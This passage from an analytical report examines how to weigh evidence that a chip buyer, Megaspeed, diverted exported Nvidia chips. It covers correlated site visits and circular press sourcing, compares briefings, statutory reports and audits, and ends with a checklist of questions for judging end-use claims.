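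These results also depend on the starting probability. BIS went to Malaysia because Megaspeed's purchases already looked suspicious, so a probability based on ordinary buyers would be too low. Someone who starts at 40 per cent and learns of one favorable visit should end at about 26 per cent, assuming the visit was not staged.

### When two reports count as one

Two favorable visits reduce the probability of diversion from 10 per cent to 3 per cent only if the second gives a diverter a fresh chance of being caught. Of the 1,000 companies, 50 diverters pass the first visit. An independent second visit catches half of them, leaving 25 diverters and about 812 honest companies.

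But the 50 who passed are no longer typical diverters. If they passed because they had prepared a convincing room, and the same host prepares the same room for the next visitor, nearly all of them will pass again. There are then 50 diverters among about 862 companies with two favorable results, or 5.8 per cent. The second visit has added nothing. (The figure is slightly higher than 5.5 per cent because some honest companies failed the second visit by accident.)

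Megaspeed lists three reviewers: BIS, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia. There is no public evidence that the company staged anything. But if it received all three in rooms it had prepared, their results would share the same weakness, however independent the reviewers are of one another. A second visit adds more if the inspector arrives without notice, picks different serial numbers from the sales records, or uses a method, such as attestation, that the company cannot defeat by preparing a room.

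Accusations can depend on one another in the same way. BIS told Nvidia about its suspicions after the 2024 visit, so Nvidia's later concern may have come partly from BIS. Senator Maria Cantwell's letter to Lutnick of 15 November 2026 cited press reports about Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and several of the reports on Megaspeed quote unnamed officials. A newspaper, a senator who cites it and a second newspaper that quotes the senator may all be relying on one official's recollection. Their repetition of the claim shows that they take it seriously, but provides no new evidence for it.

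### The three channels compared

| | Briefings | Statutory reports | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Uneven: agencies can look almost anywhere, but learn most about the targets they choose | Broad but thin: BIS must summarise a whole year's enforcement, but not the results of checks | Narrow but detailed: auditors read individual files, but only within the scope they set |
| Timeliness | Potentially the best: officials can brief within days, if they choose to | Poor: an annual cycle, and the latest BIS report was late | Usually the worst: auditors need many months, and the agency then has to respond |
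| Independence | Weak: officials often describe decisions that they made themselves | Weak: the agency selects and presents its own figures | Strong for public auditors, who choose their scope; weak where the company hires the auditor |
| Resistance to deception | Mixed: an informant may expose a staged room, but may also lie | Low: a visit that was fooled enters the total like any other | Mixed: auditors notice missing files, but not replicas behind a complete file |
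| Outside checkability | Low: the evidence is usually classified | Moderate: readers can compare years and look up court cases | High: auditors publish their methods and the agency's objections, apart from redactions |

Nearly all public information about Megaspeed has come from the first channel or from leaks and testimony. If BIS counted the June 2025 check as completed that fiscal year, it is one of the 1,840 in the annual report, but readers could not identify it there. The newer licensing report to two congressional committees does not cover Megaspeed, despite its listing, because the company is in Singapore, which is not under a US arms embargo. The inspector general's two recent audits examined checks concerning other countries.

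An audit of this case could establish details that the joint statement left out, such as the rating, the officers' trip reports and the date Nvidia reported the boxes. It could not establish what was in the boxes, because that would have required someone to open them.

### Questions for a claim about end use

Someone who hears that an exported system is, or is not, being misused could ask the following questions, roughly in this order. The early ones check what the claim is about, because it often turns out not to be about misuse of that system.

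1. Is the claim about where the equipment is, who uses it or what for? "No illicit transfer" concerns location, and a risk listing is a judgement about what may happen.
2. Who saw the evidence at first hand? Reports that lead back to one observer count once.
3. How many of the items did that person examine, out of how many sold, and on what date?
4. Did the party under examination choose the time, the rooms or the machines?
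5. How likely is the same evidence if the claim is false? A favorable rating that most smugglers could also obtain should change few minds.
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? An admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a denial, though even an admission may cover less than its listeners assume.
7. Which record would settle the matter, and who holds it? In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia's serial numbers and BIS's trip reports would be a good start. If the holder refuses to release them, there may be a lawful reason, but the claim remains unconfirmed.
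8. What decision depends on the answer? A 40 per cent chance of diversion may justify opening a box or pausing a sale long before it justifies telling the public that a company is guilty.
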